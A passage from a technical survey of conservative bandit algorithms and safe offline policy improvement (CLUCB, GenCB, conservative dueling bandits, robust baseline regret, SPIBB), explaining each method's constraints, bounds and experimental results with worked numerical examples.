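The price stays fixed because the estimation errors grow more slowly than the allowance. Over m rounds away from the baseline, the errors add up to at most cd√m, where c stands for constants and logarithms. The allowance over those rounds is at least αrm, and the best actions would have beaten the baseline by at least Δ_l m. If N₀ is the number of baseline rounds so far, the algorithm needs another one only while

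αrN₀ < cd√m − (αr + Δ_l)m.

The right-hand side can never exceed c²d²/(4(αr + Δ_l)), so N₀ has a limit that holds for any n. (The published theorem leaves the factor αr out of this limit, but the proof includes it.)

With four features, a baseline at 0.5, a best action at 0.6, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the constants in the proof still give a limit of about 70 million baseline rounds, even if θ and the feature vectors have length at most 1. CLUCB did far better in simulations with 100 actions and four features. It played the baseline for an initial period, which was longer for smaller α, and its regret per round then approached that of linear UCB within 40,000 rounds. It never broke the constraint in the first 1,000 rounds, whereas linear UCB often did.

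### A less wasteful test

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, found that conservative algorithms often play the baseline much longer than necessary. They ran a version of Conservative UCB that uses the arms' true means to check the constraint but not to choose arms. Its regret was almost the same as unconstrained UCB's, so nearly all of Conservative UCB's extra regret on that problem came from loose lower bounds in the constraint check.

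Their first improvement starts from the rewards the learner has already received. The observed total differs from the expected total only by noise, so the learner can check past rounds without knowing θ. For m rounds away from the baseline, Garcelon and colleagues subtract from the observed total a margin of

σ√(2mL) + 2L/3, with L = ln(3m²/δ),

where σ measures the noise in a single reward. Only the next action still needs the ellipsoid. The new margin does not depend on the number of features, while the ellipsoid's margin for the same total grows with √d. For 1,000 rounds on one action, with σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the new margin is about 112. The ellipsoid's margin is about 139 with four features and about 570 with a hundred.

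The second improvement changes which arm is played when the most promising one fails the test. Suppose the baseline earns 0.5, the minimum is 0.45 and the computed budget is 0.08. One arm's average lies between 0.10 and 0.90, a second arm's between 0.40 and 0.70, and a third arm's between 0.52 and 0.56. The first arm has the highest upper bound but could fall 0.35 below the minimum, which exceeds the budget, so Conservative UCB plays the baseline. Wu and colleagues' suggested variant plays the third arm, which beats the baseline, but playing it again would reveal little about its average. Garcelon and colleagues play the second arm because it has the highest upper bound of the arms that pass.

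They generated 70 ten-armed problems and reported the one on which their algorithm had the smallest advantage. On that problem, the new margin cut Conservative UCB's regret by 43%, the new selection rule cut it by 12%, and the two together cut it by more than 51%. On the corresponding linear problem, with 100 features, the selection rule alone accounted for the entire 38% improvement. This is surprising, because the new margin should matter most when there are many features. Their theorem doesn't explain the gains, since its regret bound is of the same order as CLUCB's.

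They also used real ratings of 40 jokes to simulate a new user whose tastes the learner has to discover. With an allowed loss of 1%, the regret was less than half of CLUCB's.

### Checking only at set dates

Garcelon and colleagues also study a constraint that applies only at checkpoints spaced a fixed number of rounds apart, which may suit a manager who reviews results once a month. Before each exploratory round, the learner checks whether it could still meet the minimum at the next checkpoint by playing the baseline until then. It can therefore explore first and play the baseline rounds needed to reach the minimum later. With a baseline reward of 0.5, α = 0.1 and a checkpoint every 1,000 rounds, it can try an unknown arm 100 times in a row at the start. Even if those 100 rounds yield no reward, playing the baseline for the other 900 yields 450, which is exactly the minimum.

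Less frequent checkpoints reduce the regret. If they are far enough apart, the constraint's term in the regret bound disappears, but in the running example with four features, the theorem requires at least hundreds of millions of rounds between them. In experiments of only 20,000 rounds, the extra regret over UCB shrank as the interval grew. Some remained even with a single checkpoint at the end, because the test still used pessimistic estimates.

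The learner has to know something about the schedule of checks, and a minimum interval is enough. If the manager may check at any moment, the learner must meet the constraint in every round. If the intervals are long, the learner can again incur heavy early losses, as it can under Unbalanced MOSS.

### Counting the reward actually received

All these constraints apply to expected reward, so bad luck can still push the actual reward below the minimum. Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, require the reward actually received to stay above the minimum with certainty. Their method, GenCB, turns any standard bandit algorithm into a conservative one. It lets that algorithm choose an arm whenever the total received so far would meet the minimum even if the next reward were zero. Wu and colleagues use the same check for adversarial rewards.

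When each arm has a fixed average, the constraint adds at most a constant to the expected regret. The regret that the constraint adds to CLUCB is also independent of n, but only if δ is fixed. Du and colleagues point out that researchers often set δ to 1/n, which makes the added regret grow with the logarithm of n. GenCB has no δ. Its test also has no confidence margin, so it can explore earlier. In experiments with 24 to 144 arms, GenCB had lower regret than Conservative UCB because it played the baseline less.

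The certainty depends on a baseline with a known, constant reward, such as the interest on a bank deposit. Du and colleagues note that a reward within a known range would also work if the lower end is positive. Zonlex's old page does not meet this condition if each visit brings either one click or none, because a few visits without a click could break the constraint even if Zonlex never experimented.

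Using actual rewards also makes the budget depend on luck. If a mediocre arm happens to give high rewards, the learner can explore more, while a run of low rewards from a good arm stops exploration. *SHPRR* (Nouli, Sentenac and Schiffer, 2026) studies a learner that must identify the best arm before its total shortfall against the baseline exceeds a fixed amount. Rewards above the baseline reduce this total. The learner starts with all the arms and drops the worse half after each phase, so the shortfall per trial is largest in the early phases, which still include the worst arms.

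Nouli and colleagues therefore let the learner lose more in the early phases. With eight arms and a total allowed loss of 70, an equal split gives each of the three phases about 23. A split in proportion to the number of remaining arms gives them 40, 20 and 10. In their experiments, SHPRR found the best arm at least as often as the alternatives, including one that used equal shares. Unlike in a conservative bandit, the learner can't play the baseline to recover.

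### A limit on every round

The strictest form of the constraint, in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020), requires the action in every round to have an expected reward of at least 1 − α times the baseline's, however well the learner did in earlier rounds. The paper assumes that the set of actions is convex, so any weighted average of two available actions is also available. This holds for prices and doses but not for a choice between two fixed pages.

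To compare the constraints, suppose Zonlex can set a dial anywhere from 0, its old design, to 1, a new design. The old design gives a reward of exactly 0.5 per round. The new one gives either 0 or 1, with an unknown average, and the expected reward changes linearly between the two designs. With α = 0.1, the required minimum is 0.45 per round. Zonlex has played the old design for 90 rounds.

| Constraint | Rounds at setting 1 allowed next | Further rounds allowed if four of the first ten pay 1 |
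|---|---|---|
| Expected total, checked every round | 10 | 0 |
| Received total, checked every round | 10 | 8 |
| Expected total, checked at round 1,000 | 100 | 90 |
| Expected reward of each round | 0 | 0 |

After ten rounds, the confidence margin is still so wide that the four successes add nothing in the tests on expected reward, but the test on received reward counts all four.

If the new design might earn nothing, a dial setting of λ guarantees only 0.5 × (1 − λ), so the per-round constraint limits λ to 0.1. Choosing randomly between the two designs would not help, because the constraint applies to the design that Zonlex actually shows. If the two pages were fixed and had no features in common, the learner could never try the new one.

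Small departures also produce weak evidence. If the new design is better by 0.10, a setting of 0.1 raises the reward by only 0.01. By the Hoeffding calculation, Zonlex needs 150 full-strength trials for about a 50% chance of confirming the gain, but 15,000 trials at a setting of 0.1. A constraint on the total lets it run full-strength trials in one round out of ten, so it needs about 1,500 rounds instead of 15,000.

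If the average after 1,500 rounds matches the true gain, the 95% lower bound on the full difference between the designs will have risen from −0.5 to about −0.22. The learner can then turn the dial up from 0.1 to about 0.23 and learn faster.

In *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, Lin and Moothedath (2026) present an algorithm whose first phase makes small departures from the baseline by mixing random noise into its feature vector. They prove that every action stays above the minimum if the share of noise is within a certain limit. Small departures provide weak evidence, so the algorithm pools data from many related tasks whose reward vectors share a few underlying directions. The analysis assumes that the features of the chosen actions are normally distributed in every phase, which Lin and Moothedath acknowledge is restrictive after the first phase, when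 the algorithm picks the actions that look best. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) applies the per-round constraint to several cooperating learners, each with its own problem.

### When the baseline's reward is uncertain

A learner that must also estimate the baseline's reward can compare a lower bound on its own total reward with an upper bound on the required minimum. Kazerouni and colleagues do this after canceling the baseline rounds that appear on both sides, as Conservative UCB does. The regret still grows with n at the same rate, but the two bounds can count the same error twice.

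Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, illustrates this with a new action that is identical to the baseline. Suppose the data place the reward of both between 0.4 and 0.6, and α is 0.1. The separate bounds use 0.4 for the action and 0.6 for the baseline, which gives 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.6 = −0.14, so the action appears to use up budget. But because the two rewards are equal, the action's reward exceeds the minimum by a tenth of that reward, which adds at least 0.04 to the budget.

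Cheng instead bounds the difference between the new action's reward and (1 − α) times the baseline's, as Sawarni and colleagues do with logged data. With z = φ_new − (1 − α)φ_baseline, the lower bound is ⟨θ̂, z⟩ − β√(zᵀV⁻¹z). This bound uses the same θ for both rewards, and its margin is never larger than the two separate margins combined. On the same data, the test therefore accepts every action that the test with separate bounds accepts.

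The simplest version adds each round's lower bound to a running budget and never revises that bound. An early action with a lower bound of −0.3 still counts as a loss of 0.3 even if it turns out to be excellent. A second version also recomputes the bound for the whole history in each round and uses whichever is higher, the recomputed bound or the running budget. The running budget can be higher because a new confidence ellipsoid does not always lie inside the previous one.

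Cheng compared the methods in simulations with five features, 32 new candidates per round and α = δ = 0.05. Each run began with 20 earlier observations, either of varied actions or of the baseline alone, and then continued for 200 rounds of learning. The table gives averages over 256 runs.

| Method | Baseline rounds, varied history | Gain over baseline, varied history | Baseline rounds, baseline-only history | Gain over baseline, baseline-only history |
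|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds, never revised | 88.2% | 0.84% | 94.1% | 0.07% |
| Separate bounds, recomputed | 81.6% | 1.24% | 83.8% | 0.25% |
| Contrast bound, never revised | 19.4% | 5.57% | 91.8% | 0.11% |
| Contrast bound, recomputed | 0.5% | 6.06% | 12.1% | 1.90% |
| Linear UCB, no constraint | 0% | 6.13% | 0% | 2.72% |

The contrast bound brought most of the improvement when the history was varied, but with a baseline-only history it hardly helped until the algorithm also recomputed its early pessimistic estimates. A company's log is usually closer to the baseline-only case, with plenty of data on its old page and little on anything else. The safety constraint also reduced reward more when the candidates differed more from the baseline. When they differed most, with noisy rewards and a baseline-only history, the algorithm with the recomputed contrast bound gained 19.8% over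 the baseline, while linear UCB gained 35.0%.

None of the constrained methods broke the constraint in any run, while linear UCB broke it in 16.4% of the table's runs with a baseline-only history. But 256 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 1%. The rewards in every simulation were exactly linear, θ never changed, and the learner knew how noisy the rewards were. Cheng says the study does not establish how the method would perform if these assumptions failed or on live traffic. Cheng also discloses that ChatGPT assisted with the ideas, analysis and code.

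### Learning from preferences

People often find it easier to say which of two options they prefer than to rate each one, and developers use such comparisons to fine-tune language models. In a dueling bandit, the learner shows a user two items per round and observes only which one the user prefers. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) adds a baseline constraint to this problem.

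They assume that each item has a hidden utility and that an item whose utility is higher by g wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g)), so a difference of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning. An item's score is its probability of beating the best item available in that round. The best item therefore scores 0.5, and an item with utility 1 lower scores 0.27. After every round, the total score so far, counting only the better item in each pair, must be at least (1 − α) times the baseline's total.

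The constraint uses scores because comparisons reveal only differences in utility. If every utility rose by 10, users would make the same choices. CLUCB's test needs a lower bound on total utility, and that bound may stay loose no matter how many comparisons the learner sees. Deb and colleagues construct a case where this test leads to regret proportional to the number of rounds, even though the learner knows the baseline's utilities.

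Their algorithm for linear utilities, MaxInP-BC, first discards items that the data show to be worse than another. It then proposes the pair of remaining items whose comparison is most uncertain. It computes an upper bound c on how far an item in that pair could fall short of the best item, so the better item's score is at least 0.5 − c/4. Suppose the baseline's score is 0.40 and α is 0.05, so the minimum is 0.38. A pair with c = 0.2 adds at least 0.07 to the budget, while a pair with c = 1 could use 0.13. A round with the baseline adds 0.02, so if the budget is empty, the algorithm must play the baseline for seven rounds before it can play the second pair.

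Comparing the baseline with itself would teach the learner nothing, since either copy is equally likely to win. MaxInP-BC therefore pairs the baseline with the remaining item expected to give the most information. This comparison has at least half the uncertainty of the pair it replaces, so the learner still makes progress while building up its budget. The constraint allows this pairing because only the better item counts. A user who sees the baseline next to a poor answer is therefore treated as fully served, which may be too generous if poor answers annoy people.

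With linear utilities, the constraint again adds regret that does not grow with the number of rounds. The bound on this added regret contains the factor 1/κ², where κ is the smallest slope of the winning probability over the possible utility differences. The factor is large when utilities can differ widely, because a comparison gives little information about how much better an item is if that item almost always wins. If utilities can differ by 4, the factor is about 3,200.

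A second algorithm, BTIGW-BC, handles more general utilities using a separate prediction method with a known error guarantee. Deb and colleagues compared each algorithm with its unconstrained counterpart over 10,000 rounds, in 50 runs per setting.

| | Linear utilities | General utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Items per round | 50 | 40 |
| Allowed loss α | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Lowest score relative to baseline, unconstrained | 0.839 | 0.862 |
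| Lowest score relative to baseline, constrained | 0.991 | 1.014 |
| Regret relative to unconstrained learner | 1.39 times | 2.69 times |

The unconstrained learners fell below the minimum only in roughly the first 100 rounds with linear utilities and the first 190 with general ones. Always playing the baseline would have caused 3.5 times the regret of MaxInP-BC and 2.47 times that of BTIGW-BC. The relative scores are averages over the 50 runs, so individual runs may have fallen lower.

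These results do not test the theorems directly, because Deb and colleagues tuned the algorithms' confidence margins on separate runs. For MaxInP-BC, they multiplied the theoretical margin by 0.05. Wider margins would probably have caused more baseline rounds and higher regret. They also multiplied the unconstrained learner's margin by 0.02, so the factor of 1.39 does not isolate the effect of the constraint.

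With general utilities, the extra regret was largest when α was small or there were many items to choose from. When α was at least 0.05 or there were only ten items per round, BTIGW-BC matched or beat the unconstrained learner, which still broke the constraint.

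## 2016 to 2019: falling back on the baseline state by state

A learner that has only a fixed log can't build up a budget for experiments. It can protect performance only by choosing carefully where to depart from the baseline. The 2015 test of Thomas and colleagues accepts or rejects a policy as a whole, so one poorly supported change can lead it to reject a policy with many good ones.

Suppose a shop's new policy changes how it treats both regular customers, who make up 90% of its visitors, and lapsed customers, who make up the other 10%. The shop has plenty of data on regular customers and estimates their gain at 0.05, give or take 0.02. It has little data on lapsed customers and estimates their gain at zero, give or take 0.60. Over all customers, the estimated gain is 0.045 with a margin of about 0.06, if the two errors are independent, so the policy fails. If the shop used the new policy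 only for regular customers, the estimated gain would still be 0.045, but the margin would be 0.018, so the policy would pass.

The abstention method of Sawarni and colleagues makes this kind of split for single decisions. With several decisions in a row, the parts of a policy affect each other. A change in how the shop treats regular customers also changes how many of them lapse, so the shop can't judge the two groups separately.

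### A set of plausible models

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, deal with these interactions by building a model of the environment that gives an estimated probability of each next state for every state and action. If 30 of 100 lapsed customers who received a coupon became regular customers again, the estimated probability is 0.30. Given the rewards, which Petrik and colleagues assume are known, the model predicts the return of any policy.

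A model avoids the main weakness of importance weighting, whose need for data can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, illustrate this using a problem with one state and two actions. If the old policy chose at random, a log of 1,000 episodes with 20 decisions each contains about 10,000 observations of each action, enough to predict any policy's return accurately. Importance weighting would need a far larger log to evaluate a policy that always takes the same action. However, a model's states must capture everything that affects what happens next, which importance weighting does not require.

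The model will contain errors, so Petrik and colleagues consider every model that lies close enough to the estimated one. They measure the distance between two sets of probabilities by adding up the absolute differences. A model in which 40% of lapsed customers return and 60% do not lies 0.2 away from one with 30% and 70%. For a state-action pair with N observations, the largest distance they allow is

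e = √( (2/N) ln(|S||A|2^|S|/δ) ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true environment lies within this distance of the estimate for every pair at once. With 25 states, four actions and δ = 0.05, e is about 0.32 after 500 observations. After 12 observations it exceeds 2, the largest distance possible, so any outcome is still plausible.

### Worst-case gain and worst-case return

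An older approach, the robust Markov decision process, finds the policy with the highest return in its worst plausible model. To protect the baseline, the learner then deploys this policy only if its worst-case return exceeds the baseline's best-case return. Petrik and colleagues instead maximize the worst-case gain:

max over π of min over M of [ J(π, M) − J(π_b, M) ],

where π_b is the baseline, M ranges over the plausible models and J(π, M) is the performance of π in model M. They call this minimizing robust baseline regret. The solution is never worse than the baseline if the true environment is among the plausible models, because the learner can always choose the baseline itself, whose gain is zero.

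The two approaches differ because the older one evaluates the two policies in different models. Suppose both policies eventually reach a state whose outcome is very uncertain. The baseline earns 10 if things go well there and −10 if they go badly. The new policy makes a better decision earlier and then behaves the same way, so it earns 11 or −9, which is 1 more than the baseline in either case. The older test compares a new policy's worst return with the baseline's best return, 10, so it rejects this policy for its −9 and would also reject an exact copy of the baseline for its −10.

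The goals also favor different policies. In another example from Petrik and colleagues, there are two plausible models.

| Policy | Return in model 1 | Return in model 2 | Worst-case return | Worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New policy A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New policy B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A or B with equal probability | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Policy B has the best worst-case return, but it improves on the baseline only if model 2 is correct. Choosing randomly between A and B gains 0.5 in both models. Randomization helps here, although an ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that does not randomize. Petrik and colleagues prove that the guaranteed gain with randomization can exceed any given multiple of the best non-randomized policy's guaranteed gain.

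They also bound how far their solution can fall below the optimal policy. The bound depends on the model's errors, weighted by how often the optimal policy or the baseline visits each state. If the learner treats the estimated model as correct, the bound depends instead on the largest error in any state. The older method with its test has the same bound as robust baseline regret, but it can lose far more in the example with the uncertain state.

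### Why the exact solution is impractical

Finding the worst-case return of a policy is fairly easy, because an imaginary opponent can work backwards through the states and choose the worst outcome for the policy in each. Finding the worst-case gain over the baseline is harder, because the opponent has to choose one model that makes the new policy do badly and the baseline do well. An outcome that hurts the new policy in one state may hurt the baseline even more, depending on how often each policy reaches that state, which depends on the outcomes in other states.

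Petrik and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, even for a single fixed policy. A fast algorithm for it could also determine whether any given logical formula can be true, which no known method does quickly in every case.

Their approximation assumes that the model has no error for the baseline's own actions. The baseline's return is then the same in every plausible model, so maximizing the worst-case gain reduces to maximizing the worst-case return, which is tractable. The method still evaluates other actions under the worst plausible model, so it tends to keep the baseline's action where data on the alternatives are scarce.

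This assumption is reasonable if the baseline generated the log and always takes the same action in each state. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, object that the approximation treats the whole model as exact, and so offers no protection, if the baseline takes every action some of the time. They add that the approximation needs a separate test to keep its guarantee, and that this test consistently failed in their experiments.

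Petrik and colleagues tested the approximation on a simulated website whose 36 states represented a customer's satisfaction and progress through the site. The baseline was the best policy that ignored satisfaction. Over 40 runs, the approximation improved on the baseline and did much better than the other methods when there were few samples, while trusting the estimated model could do much worse than the baseline. A random policy collected the data, so the result does not depend on data made up mostly of the baseline's actions.

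The second experiment simulated a battery owner who buys and sells electricity. The battery's physics was known, and only the price movements were uncertain. The approximation did best in most cases, but the results are averages over only five runs. Neither experiment had enough runs to measure rare failures.

Others have since developed the idea of worst-case gain. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) considers single decisions where, because of hidden factors, a treatment's effect is known only to lie within a range. If the policy has no other limits, maximizing worst-case gain means keeping the baseline's decision whenever that range includes zero. For longer episodes, *ARMOR* (2022) trains an adversarial model of the environment to find a policy with a good worst-case gain over any chosen baseline, even one that didn't collect the data. In theory, the resulting policy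 is no worse than the baseline for a range of settings known beforehand.

### Copying the baseline where data are thin

Laroche and colleagues avoid the difficult search for a worst case. When an action has too few observations in a given state, their method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), copies the baseline's probability for that action. Laroche and Trichelair (2017) introduced it in a preprint with the same title. "Bootstrapping" here does not refer to the statistical bootstrap.

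The version with a proven guarantee is called Π_b-SPIBB, after Π_b, the set of policies that copy the baseline in this way. It works as follows:

1. It estimates a model from the log, using the average reward for each state-action pair and the observed frequency of each next state.
2. It counts how often each pair appears and lists every pair with fewer than N∧ observations. This list is the bootstrapped set.
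3. Starting from the baseline, it uses the model to estimate the value of each action under the current policy.
4. In each state, it gives the actions on the list exactly the probabilities they have under the baseline. It gives all the remaining probability to the best action not on the list.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops changing.

The result is the best policy in Π_b according to the estimated model. The computation takes about as long as ordinary policy iteration.

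The method needs the baseline's action probabilities, while the test of Thomas and colleagues needs only a performance floor and the probabilities of the logged actions. Laroche and colleagues consider this requirement natural because the aim is to improve an existing policy. If the baseline's probabilities are unknown, the learner can estimate them from the log, as *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

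Copying the baseline limits how quickly the policy can change. If the baseline takes an action in 1% of its visits to a state and N∧ is 10, the log must contain about 1,000 visits to that state before SPIBB may take the action more often than the baseline does. If the baseline never takes an action and generated the whole log, SPIBB will never take it either.

### One state in detail

Suppose that when a lapsed customer visits, a shop's baseline does nothing with probability 0.5, sends an email with probability 0.3 and sends a coupon with probability 0.2. The log contains 40 such visits, in which the shop did nothing 20 times, sent an email 12 times and sent a coupon 8 times. With N∧ = 10, only the coupon is on the list. The estimated value is 0.40 for doing nothing and 0.50 for the email.

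Laroche and colleagues also propose a relaxed variant, Π_≤b-SPIBB, which can give a rarely seen action less probability than the baseline does, but never more. The table shows the probabilities of doing nothing, sending an email and sending a coupon, in that order.

| Method | Coupon's estimated value is 0.90 | Coupon's estimated value is 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
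| Unconstrained learning | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Π_b (proven) | 0, 0.8, 0.2 | 0, 0.8, 0.2 |
| Π_≤b (relaxed) | 0, 0.8, 0.2 | 0, 1, 0 |

When the coupon looks good, unconstrained learning sends it to everyone based on eight observations. Both SPIBB variants keep the probability of sending the coupon at 0.2 and shift the probability of doing nothing to the email. When the coupon looks bad, the relaxed variant stops sending it, as unconstrained learning does, while the proven variant still sends it to a fifth of these customers.

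The next table shows the true expected values if the coupon's estimate is badly wrong, the other two estimates are correct, and the policy elsewhere stays the same.

| Method | Estimated 0.90, truly 0.10 | Estimated 0.10, truly 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Unconstrained learning | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Π_b (proven) | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Π_≤b (relaxed) | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The proven variant gains 0.05 in both cases. It sends as many coupons as the baseline, so the coupon's value cancels out. All of the gain comes from sending an email instead of doing nothing in half of the visits. The relaxed variant does worse than the baseline if it drops a good action after a run of bad luck, so the proof does not cover it.

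When the coupon really is worth 0.90, this protection greatly reduces earnings, from 0.90 with unconstrained learning to 0.58 with either variant. But both variants still send some coupons, so about ten more visits would bring the count to the threshold. If the relaxed variant has dropped the coupon, the data it collects from then on will contain no more evidence about the coupon. Laroche and colleagues note that the proven variant may therefore be preferable when the learner repeatedly collects new data.

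An earlier version of the paper, *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2018), tried banning rarely seen actions. This often made the policy worse than the baseline, because it also removed good actions. Another early variant hands control back to the baseline for the rest of the episode after any rarely seen action. It has a proven guarantee, but it can't use what the learner has learned about later states.

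### What the theorem promises

For the proven variant, Laroche and colleagues show that with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's true performance is at least the baseline's minus the slack

ζ = (4V/(1 − γ)) √( (2/N∧) ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ) ) − G.

V is the largest possible absolute value of a return. The factor 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 for γ = 0.95, reflects how far ahead the policy's actions matter. A small error in the model affects every later step, so the slack is larger when later rewards count for more.

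The square root is the largest error that the proof allows for any pair not on the list. Quadrupling the threshold N∧ halves this error. Inside the logarithm, |S||A| is the number of pairs whose estimates must all be accurate. The factor 2^|S| appears because the estimates must be accurate for every possible group of next states. With 25 states, four actions and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 25.6, of which this factor accounts for 17.3.

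G is the new policy's gain over the baseline in the estimated model, and the learner can calculate it before deployment. If G exceeds the first term, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real improvement; otherwise, the theorem allows a loss. A small ζ requires a much higher threshold than the experiments used, so their results are separate evidence about how the method performs with low thresholds.

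The proof avoids needing accurate estimates for rarely seen actions by treating a well-observed action, together with any rarely seen actions that follow it, as one long step that ends at the next well-observed action. The new policy copies the baseline's probabilities for the rarely seen actions, so these long steps unfold as they did in the log. The log therefore contains as many examples of each long step as of the action that starts it. This works only if the baseline collected the data.

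Petrik and colleagues had proved a similar bound for a learner that relies on the estimated model everywhere. That bound depends on the state-action pair with the fewest observations, and in every experiment that Laroche and colleagues ran, some pair was so rare that the bound was useless. SPIBB's bound depends instead on N∧, which the user chooses.

### The gridworld experiment

Laroche and colleagues first tested SPIBB on a 5 × 5 grid with four actions. The agent moves in the chosen direction 75% of the time, in the opposite direction 5% of the time and to each side 10% of the time. It starts in one corner and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner. The discount factor is 0.95, so shorter routes give higher returns. The baseline's performance is 0.4, equivalent to a trip of about 18 moves, and the optimal policy's is 0.6, equivalent to about 10 moves.

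They repeated the experiment 100,000 times for each log size, from 10 to 10,000 episodes. In each run, they generated a random log, trained a policy with each algorithm and calculated the policy's true expected return. They reported the mean return over all runs and over the worst 1% (1,000 runs).

This tail is over datasets. Each run contributes one number, the expected return of the policy learned from that run's log, so a low score means an unlucky log led to a bad policy. The measure does not capture variation between episodes of the same policy. A policy that earns 1 in half of its episodes and nothing in the rest scores 0.5, the same as a policy that earns 0.5 every time. For a company with a single log, the tail over datasets is the relevant one for deciding whether to trust the training method, but a good result on it does not rule out bad episodes for individual customers.

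Unconstrained learning improved on the baseline on average but sometimes produced disastrous policies, even from large logs. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that a large log may contain them only once or twice. If one of these actions happens to succeed, the model predicts that it will succeed reliably, and the learner produces a policy that depends on it.

In the worst 1% of runs, both SPIBB variants stayed above the baseline, except that the proven variant fell slightly below it with a low threshold and only ten episodes. The relaxed variant did better than the proven one on both measures, although it has no guarantee. A likely reason is that the baseline tends to avoid bad actions, so actions it rarely takes are usually worth dropping. With N∧ = 20, both variants stayed above the baseline on small logs and came close to the optimum on large ones.

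### How the rival methods did

The competing methods included the importance-weighting method of Thomas and colleagues. Laroche and colleagues used its t-test version because they found the truncated bound too conservative and the BCa bootstrap too slow. They tried ten values of δ from 0.1 to 1 and found the best compromise between average and worst-case results at δ = 0.9, a nominal confidence of only 10%.

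At that level, a t-test's "lower bound" is about 1.3 standard errors above the estimate instead of below it. The method still almost never fell below the baseline in the worst 1% of runs, perhaps because its candidates included mixtures with the baseline. But such a test does not provide a high-confidence guarantee. The result is also little evidence of how the method would do at 95% confidence, which the experiment did not include.

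Petrik and colleagues developed two other competing methods. The robust method maximizes worst-case return, and the reward-adjusted method subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely seen state-action pairs. Each is supposed to deploy its policy only if a pessimistic estimate of the policy's return exceeds an optimistic estimate of the baseline's. These tests failed every time, so both methods would always have returned the baseline. The robust method never passed with fewer than 50,000 episodes. Laroche and colleagues therefore reported how the policies would have performed without the tests.

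Without its test, the robust method did worse than unconstrained learning. It learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful and it was certain to get no reward. The reward-adjusted method did well on average with a penalty of 0.003/√N for a pair with N observations, but it had some disastrous runs on small logs. The theory required a coefficient of about 100, but the method already avoided the goal at 0.004, and at 0.002 it behaved like unconstrained learning.

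These comparisons ignore the competing methods' formal guarantees, but SPIBB's thresholds were also too low for its theorem to guarantee much. The settings were chosen using each policy's true performance, which a company would not know before deployment. SPIBB's practical advantage is that it worked with a wide range of thresholds, whereas the reward-adjusted method needed a precise penalty.

Laroche and colleagues repeated the experiment with logs from a policy that chose every action with equal probability. Both SPIBB variants still did much better than the competing algorithms, but they sometimes fell below the baseline when N∧ was 10 or below and the log had at most 20 episodes. The proven variant was slightly better than the relaxed one this time. In these logs, an action's rarity was no longer a sign that it was bad, which supports the explanation for the relaxed variant's earlier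 success. Unconstrained learning stayed above the baseline from 100 episodes on, so there was much less need for protection when the log contained varied actions.

### Good and bad baselines

The next experiment used randomly generated environments, again with 100,000 runs. Each environment had 50 states according to the main text, but 25 according to the appendix. Each state had four actions, and each action could lead to four other states. The only reward came from reaching the hardest state to get to. The baseline's performance ranged from 10% to 90% of the way from a random policy to the optimal one, and the logs contained 10 to 2,000 episodes.

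With the worst baseline, unconstrained learning and the reward-adjusted method did best, on average and in the worst 1% of runs. SPIBB copied too much of the bad baseline when the log was small but caught up on larger logs.

With the best baseline, the relaxed variant had the highest average, followed by the reward-adjusted method, the proven variant and unconstrained learning. Only the SPIBB variants avoided large losses in the worst 1% of runs, though they could still fall somewhat below the baseline, as the theorem allows. Laroche and colleagues regard even a loss of half the distance between the baseline and the optimal policy as a good result with this baseline, where it leaves the policy 85% of the way from random to optimal.

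### A version for neural networks

SPIBB counts visits to individual states, which is impossible when states are continuous measurements that never repeat exactly. Laroche and colleagues adapted it to the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method in which a neural network estimates the value of each action.

DQN trains the network to predict the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It normally uses the highest estimate among the available actions as that value. SPIBB-DQN instead uses the value of the policy that SPIBB would follow. In the shop example, with estimates of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.90, ordinary DQN values the state at 0.90. SPIBB-DQN values it at 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.58, so a lucky result with the coupon would inflate the values of earlier states much less.

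SPIBB-DQN replaces the count for each action with a pseudo-count, which adds up how similar the current state is to each logged state in which the system took that action. A logged state at a distance of 0.2 adds 0.8, and one at a distance of 1 or more adds nothing.

The test used a simulated helicopter with nine possible combinations of thrust. Landing near a target corner earned up to 10, while landing far away or flying too fast earned as little as −1. The baseline came from a DQN whose training had stopped early. Laroche and colleagues generated 20 logs of each size, with 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 transitions, and trained 15 networks on each log for every threshold. This gave 300 runs per setting, so they reported the worst 10% instead of the worst 1%.

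Ordinary DQN was much worse than the baseline. It averaged about −0.5 on the smallest logs, and its worst 10% of runs received the lowest possible score. SPIBB-DQN beat the baseline on average with any threshold of at least 1, and in the worst 10% of runs with a threshold of at least 8. The reward-adjusted method scored far below the baseline at every penalty tested.

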